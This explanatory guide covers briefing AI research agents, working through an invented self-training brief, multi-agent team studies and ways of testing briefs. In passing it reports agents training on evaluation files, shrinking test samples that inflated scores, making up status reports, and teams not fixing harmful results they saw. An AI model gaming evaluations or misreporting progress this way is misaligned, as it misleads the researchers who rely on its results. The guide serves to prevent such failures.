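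Information can also get lost when sub-agents report back to the lead agent. To avoid what it calls a "game of telephone", Anthropic had sub-agents save their results as files and send the lead agent a reference to them. If a summary leaves out the number of seeds, for example, the lead agent can then check the original table.

### A shared specification and someone to enforce it

Even when every sub-agent has clear instructions, the team can neglect a requirement of the whole task. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) compared single Claude agents with teams of one manager and eight programmers. One task was to write a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and cost no more than $1,000 per patient. It couldn't meet both targets, so the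 agents had to decide how to balance them.

The teams' programs generally missed more cases. With Claude Mythos Preview, the share of cases caught was about 59 percentage points lower for the team than for the single agent. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, the difference was only about one point. Team members tested the finished program less often and were less likely to fix harmful results they noticed. Srinivasan and colleagues call this diffusion of responsibility.

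They then tried several remedies. In one, the manager wrote a safety specification for the whole system before dividing up the work, and shared it with every programmer. In another, the manager made one programmer responsible for the whole system's safety, with permission to change any file. The table gives the average improvement over the ordinary team, adjusted for differences between the models.

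| Arrangement | More sepsis cases caught, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Group chat | 12.5 |
| Shared specification | 15.2 |
| One agent responsible for safety | 26.4 |
| Specification and responsible agent | 31.8 |
| Single agent instead of a team | 24.1 |

The gain from group chat was not statistically significant. The specification helped modestly on average, but its effect varied between models. It hardly changed how often the agents tested the program or discovered harm, so Srinivasan and colleagues think it mainly made each programmer more cautious. The responsible agent restored the testing and repairs. Combining it with the specification was also the most reliable arrangement in a second task, a program that recommends news articles, where the specification alone again gave inconsistent results. Having agents review each other's work didn't reliably help in either task.

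All the agents were Claude models, and the study measured how they balanced safety against cost or popularity. It didn't test whether a team keeps to a research question, but the same gap could easily appear there. In the mathematics example, one sub-agent might prepare the training data and another the final test, each following its instructions correctly, while nobody checks whether the two sets overlap. The lead agent could send both of them the original question and rules, and give a third sub-agent responsibility for checking the combined result and the authority to stop the run.

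## What does a complete brief look like?

A lab studying self-training could send an agent a one-line brief: "Find out whether training a small language model on its own filtered answers improves its accuracy on unseen mathematics problems." That might be enough for a colleague who knew the project, but an agent with no other context can go wrong in many ways.

| Words in the request | Wrong turn they allow |
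|---|---|
| "a small language model" | The agent picks a model that has already had this kind of training |
| "its own" | A stronger model writes the answers |
| "filtered" | The agent keeps answers that look well written, whether or not they are correct |
| "improves" | The agent tries twenty settings and reports the best |
| "accuracy" | The model learns the answer format, and the score rises without better arithmetic |
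| "unseen" | The training data contains copies of the test problems |
| No word about when to stop | The agent adjusts the learning rate all night |

Reading the literature could make some of these mistakes more likely. *Beyond Rejection Sampling* (2026) describes filtering answers that a teacher model wrote, so an agent that looks up the technique will find versions in which the answers aren't the model's own. The paper also proposes training on selected wrong attempts alongside correct ones, and reports that this beats the plain filter on several mathematics tests. An agent could sensibly switch to that method and never answer the lab's question. The number of answers to generate per problem is also unsettled. Researchers commonly generate several, and the single answer in *LightReasoner* is a simplification.

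### The finished brief

All the names and figures in this brief are invented.

> **Question.** Does training our small model on its own filtered answers change its accuracy on unseen mathematics problems, and if so, in which direction and by how much? "Its own" means that no other model writes or edits the answers. "Filtered" means that we keep only answers whose final number is correct.
>
> **Decision.** We are deciding whether to buy human-written solutions. We will buy them only if the gain is below 2 points. If the result is unclear, we will run a larger test.
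>
> **What we know.** The untrained model scores about 62%. It loses many marks for format, so a gain may have little to do with mathematics. Scores from identical training runs have a standard deviation of about 1 point.
>
> **Data and tools.** The model is in "small-1b". "pool" has 7,000 training problems, and "practice" has 1,000 test problems that you can use freely. The final test is on another machine, and you can submit only one batch of models to it.
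>
> **Constraints.** Use no other model's answers, because that would test a different method. Run "overlap.py" on every training file, because leaked test problems would inflate the score. Use "score.py" and its prompt unchanged, so that scores stay comparable. These rules have no exceptions. Everything else is your choice.
>
> **Earlier failure.** In January, one run gained 6 points, but we found 212 test questions in its training data. Without them, the gain was 0.4 points. We checked only for exact copies. This was one run at one learning rate, so it is weak evidence about self-training. The log is in "january".
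>
> **Success.** Give the average gain with a 95% interval, and estimate how much comes from formatting. "At least 2 points", "below 2 points" and "too close to call" are all good answers if the interval supports them.
>
> **Budget.** You have four GPUs and 30 GPU-hours, until 08:00. One training run takes about 2 GPU-hours. Use up to 10 to choose settings, then train five models that differ only in random seed. Add seeds only if the scores vary more than expected, never because of the size of the gain. Then run the final test and stop.
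>
> **When to ask.** Before 19:00, ask about anything that would change the design. After that, make reversible choices yourself and note them. Stop only if continuing would break a constraint.
>
> **Report.** Write one page, with the answer first. List every run and every assumption. Mark anything you haven't checked. Mention promising ideas outside the question, but don't pursue them.

Five seeds with a standard deviation of 1 point give a 95% interval of about 1.2 points on either side of the average (2.78 × 1/√5). The limited number of test problems widens it a little. A measured gain between 0.8 and 3.2 points would therefore leave the lab undecided. If the lab can't accept that, it should find more computing time before the run starts.

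### What each part is for

The table uses the three grades of evidence introduced at the start: controlled comparisons, case studies and maker's advice. It marks where none of these exists.

| Part | Error it prevents | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Question | The agent answers a neighbouring question | Controlled comparisons, by Pu and colleagues on office and coding tasks and by Wen, Dong and colleagues on literature searches |
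| Decision | The agent refines a gain that already settles the matter, or favours the cheaper answer | Maker's advice for giving the purpose; controlled comparisons for neutral wording, by Allen and Peterson and by Miao and colleagues |
| What we know | The agent mistakes better formatting for better mathematics | Controlled comparison on practical computer tasks, by Huang and colleagues |
| Data and tools | The agent uses the wrong files | Controlled comparison by Pu and colleagues on office and coding tasks |
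| Constraints | The agent breaks a rule it never read, and the report looks fine | Controlled comparison for the rules, by Huang and colleagues; maker's advice for the reasons |
| Earlier failure | The agent repeats the leak, or abandons self-training after one poor result | Controlled comparison of fuller and barer records, by Lee and colleagues; no test of this layout |
| Success | The agent forces a positive result | Controlled comparison on coding tasks, by Zhong and colleagues, for giving agents an honest way to stop |
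| Budget | The agent tunes all night, or adds seeds until the gain looks convincing | Statistical reasoning; no test of the wording |
| When to ask | The agent guesses about the design, or waits until morning for a reply | Controlled comparisons for early questions, by Li and colleagues and by Feng and colleagues; maker's advice for the wording |
| Report | The agent leaves out guesses and failed runs | Maker's advice, with a test that Anthropic mentions but doesn't publish |

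For progress reports, Anthropic advises telling Claude Fable 5 to check each claim against a tool result from the same session before reporting it. Anthropic says this nearly eliminated made-up status reports, even on tasks designed to provoke them. The instruction to mark unchecked claims is a shorter version of this and might work less well.

A closely related experiment supports the leak rule. In *Identical Runs, Different Results*, Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026) had agents improve a program that predicts late flights. They tested three agents on two models and ran each combination 52 times, for 312 runs. The rules allowed training on one file and evaluation on another. Five runs also trained on the evaluation file, and five others broke a different data rule. Those ten runs included the seven highest scores in the study.

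A written ban on using the public answers may help. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka report that an explicit instruction mostly ended the practice in a study of 34 tasks by Chen and colleagues, but they still recommend keeping the answers behind a scoring program. The lab does this by putting the final test on another machine.

The flight study also shows that results can depend heavily on what counts as "unseen". On flights from the following year, the finished programs kept only a third of their improvement. The lab would have a similar problem if its final test were much more like the training problems than like the problems the lab cares about.

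Testing only one model also limits what the lab can conclude. In a case study by Zimmer and colleagues, an agent changed the order in which a compression method processed a language model's weights. The change reduced perplexity, a measure of prediction error, by 74% on a Llama model but by only 0.1% on a Gemma model. This limit is acceptable here because the lab is deciding about one model, but the lab shouldn't present the answer as a fact about small models in general.

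The last line of the brief can keep an agent from pursuing a useful discovery. Zimmer and colleagues asked another agent to repair a method for removing weights from language models. The agent showed that the method was mathematically flawed, and while debugging it noticed an imbalance in the model. It used this observation to write a ten-line correction that reduced perplexity by 18% to 50%. An agent following the lab's brief would have mentioned the idea without pursuing it. That seems right when the lab needs an answer by morning, but an exploratory brief should leave the line out.

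### An amendment and a sub-agent's brief

Suppose the lab loses some of its computing time during the evening.

> **Amendment 1, 12 May, 22:15.** This replaces the GPU limits under "Budget". A colleague needs two of the GPUs, so you now have 18 GPU-hours in total, including the 7 you have used. Stop choosing settings, abandon any trial still running, and use the best settings so far. Train the five models next, because the decision depends on the interval. Everything else in the brief stands.

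Without the reason, an agent might train only three models to save time, and keep looking for better settings. Three seeds would give an interval of about 2.5 points either side of the average, twice as wide as the interval from five. The amendment changes a limit but not the question, which is probably safer than changing the goal so late, given what Gulati and colleagues found.

The lead agent may also hand part of the work to a sub-agent. It could send this brief to one that checks the filter:

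> **Task.** Estimate how often our filter makes mistakes. Take 100 answers it kept and 100 it rejected, at random, from "pool-answers". Decide whether each final number is correct. **Purpose.** We are testing whether a small model improves by training on its own correct answers. A poor filter would make that test misleading. **Return.** Save a table of every mistake as "filter-check.csv". Send me the file's location and the two error rates, with 95% intervals. **Limits.** "Use no other model's answers, because that would test a different method." So don't correct the answers you read. Don't change the filter or train anything. Another agent is looking for leaked test problems. **Effort.** Use about 15 tool calls and no more than an hour.

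The lead agent copies the rule word for word and explains how it applies, since a helpful sub-agent might otherwise repair the wrong answers and save them. It omits the January failure, the GPU budget and the final test because the sub-agent needs none of them. The effort limit follows Anthropic's example. Its early research agents sometimes started 50 sub-agents for a simple query, so Anthropic added rough limits to the prompts, such as 3 to 10 tool calls for finding a fact and 10 to 15 per sub-agent for a direct comparison.

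### How published templates differ

Zimmer and colleagues describe a fairly complete template in *The Agentic Researcher* (March 2026). The researcher brings a plan with goals, metrics, constraints, approaches already tried, and promising directions. The agent asks about anything unclear, reads the project's files and writes the detailed instructions itself. It then drafts a work plan and starts once the researcher approves it.

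A public copy of the framework's instruction file, *Research Agent Instructions*, ends with a project form. The form has fields for the goal, the main metric, the exact command that measures it, the baseline, fixed constraints, suggested methods, references, the computing budget and any files the agent must not modify. It also has a field that the lab's brief lacks, the "minimum decision scale", which is the smallest model or problem whose results may count as evidence. The lab doesn't need this field because it has fixed the model, but a brief for an agent that can choose its own model size would need it.

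The form has no field for the decision or for earlier failures. The second omission is surprising, because Zimmer and colleagues found a write-up of previous attempts especially useful. The form does have a notes field, but a researcher in a hurry could easily leave it empty.

The ten rules above the form come from Zimmer and colleagues, who worded them so that a person can check whether the agent followed them. A rule like "Be rigorous" would be too vague to check. The table gives six of the rules.

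| Rule | Failure behind it |
|---|---|
| Never manipulate evaluation | An agent tested on fewer samples to save time, which happened to improve the score |
| Change one variable per experiment | Agents combined a successful change with a new idea, so nobody could tell which one helped |
| Evaluate in tiers | Agents ran full tests after tiny edits, or dropped ideas after toy trials |
| Bound your expectations | Agents reported small gains without finding out how large a gain was possible |
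| Record everything | Results disappeared when the context window was cleared |
| Verify before claiming | A formula looked plausible but was missing a factor of two |

OpenAI's *Deep research*, a guide for developers, covers agents that search for sources and write reports. In ChatGPT, smaller models first ask the user clarifying questions and then rewrite the request as a detailed prompt. Developers who call the research model directly get neither step, so the model starts work without asking for missing information. OpenAI therefore provides sample instructions for rewriting a request. The rewritten request should include every detail the user gave, name preferred sources and specify the output format.

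In their template, Zimmer and colleagues try to fill gaps in the brief through conversation before the work starts, while OpenAI's sample instructions say to mark an essential but unstated detail as open and never to invent one. Leaving a detail open is sensible for OpenAI's example, comparing surfboards. But if the mathematics brief leaves the choice of model open, the agent could give a good answer about a model the lab doesn't use.

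They also differ in how much procedure they prescribe. Zimmer and colleagues prescribe an eight-step cycle for each experiment, while OpenAI's sample mostly describes the report and gives very little instruction on how to do the research. The lab's brief prescribes only the comparison. Anthropic warns that instructions written for earlier models are often too prescriptive for Claude Fable 5 and can lower the quality of its work, so some of the ten rules may already be unnecessary.

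Two of the rules are debatable even for older models. The first, changing one variable at a time, makes a result easy to interpret but can miss two changes that help only together. Zimmer and colleagues' agent dealt with this by testing two improvements separately and then in combination. The second rule forbids drawing any conclusion from small trials, because Zimmer and colleagues had seen extensions that did nothing for small models improve larger ones by 7% to 11%. Yet the agents in Anthropic's weak-to-strong study did better when they first checked an assumption with a small experiment. The two approaches are compatible if a small trial tests whether the filter works and a full run measures the gain.

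OpenAI's advice on detail is mixed. Its sample instructions include the heading "Maximize Specificity and Detail", while OpenAI Forum's *Exploring Deep Research* (2025) advises users to "avoid over-instructing the model". These can both be right if users describe exactly what they want but give few instructions on how to get it.

### Testing a brief

None of these templates comes with a test against a plainer brief. Someone who suspects that part of their brief is useless can remove it and compare the results.

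1. Choose one part to remove, and decide in advance how large a difference would matter.
2. Run both versions the same number of times with the same model, tools and budget. Alternate between them, because a hosted model can change from one day to the next.
3. Check every run for broken rules before judging its quality, and count the breaches separately.
4. Remove the version labels, shuffle the reports and give them to a judge who doesn't know which brief produced which report.
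5. Score every report against the same questions, and compare the averages.

The judge can be a person or a language model. Anthropic's model judge scores research reports on factual accuracy, citation accuracy, completeness, source quality and sensible use of tools. Anthropic found that one call with one prompt agreed with people better than several specialised judges. For the mathematics brief, the judge should also check whether the report answers the lab's question and whether the stated interval supports the answer. *MARO* (2026) cites evidence that the order and length of answers bias model judges, and that these judges favour their own writing, so it is safer to vary the order and use a judge from another provider.

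Removing the labels may not hide which brief produced each report. If only the complete brief mentions buying solutions, a grader can tell that a report discussing the purchase came from that brief. Scoring each report on fixed questions, such as whether all the answers came from the small model, leaves less room for bias than asking which report is better.

One run of each version is weak evidence of which brief is better. Suppose the judge scores reports out of 100, and scores for reports from the same brief are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 10 points. The weaker brief will often score higher by chance.

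| True difference between the briefs | Weaker brief wins, one run each | Weaker brief wins, three runs each | Runs needed per version |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 36% | 27% | 64 |
| 10 points | 24% | 11% | 16 |
| 20 points | 8% | 1% | 4 |

The last column uses an approximation that Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka also use:

runs per version = 16 × (standard deviation)² / (difference)²

This gives an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. Halving the difference quadruples the number of runs needed. When only a few runs are needed, the formula slightly underestimates the number.

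Real agents vary about this much. In the flight study, a larger model was clearly better on average, but the smaller model came out ahead in 28% of comparisons of one run each. Between agents running on the same model, with three runs each, the weaker agent came out ahead in 28% to 44% of possible comparisons.

Agents' success rates can vary between runs even at temperature 0, the setting meant to remove randomness from the model's sampling. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) found this in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, where they repeated 500 coding tasks ten times with each of several agents. Runs often diverged within the first few percent of their text and then followed different strategies. One agent solved 34.4% of the tasks on an average attempt, 52.9% at least once in five attempts, and 15.5% in all five.

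Pass-or-fail results are just as uncertain. Anthropic says that early changes to a prompt can raise the success rate from 30% to 80%, and that about 20 test queries were often enough to see such effects. With one run of each version, the better prompt would pass and the worse one fail only 56% of the time (0.8 × 0.7). Both would get the same result 38% of the time, and only the worse prompt would pass 6% of the time.

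Running each version several times and comparing only the best reports means choosing runs after seeing the results, which *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) warns against. It is still fine to use the best report if it follows the rules. In the flight study, keeping the best rule-abiding result of three attempts reliably gave a better program, although three attempts were far too few to rank the agents.

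Testing all ten parts of the lab's brief with 16 runs per version would take 176 runs, including 16 of the complete brief. At 30 GPU-hours per run, the total is 5,280 GPU-hours, far more than is worth spending on the original question. Search tasks are much cheaper. Google's *Gemini Deep Research Agent*, a guide for developers, estimates $1 to $3 for a typical task, so 176 of them would cost roughly $180 to $530. But ten comparisons could easily produce a false alarm, so it is better to test only the one or two parts that someone is considering cutting.

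For an overnight experiment, the lab could stop each run once the agent has written its plan and have the judge score the plans. This would take little compute and catch misreadings of the question, though it would miss drift and most cheating.

Some parts of a brief also overlap. The lab's brief mentions leaked test problems under both "Constraints" and "Earlier failure", so removing either mention might change nothing. Before cutting the warning altogether, the lab would have to test a version with neither mention.
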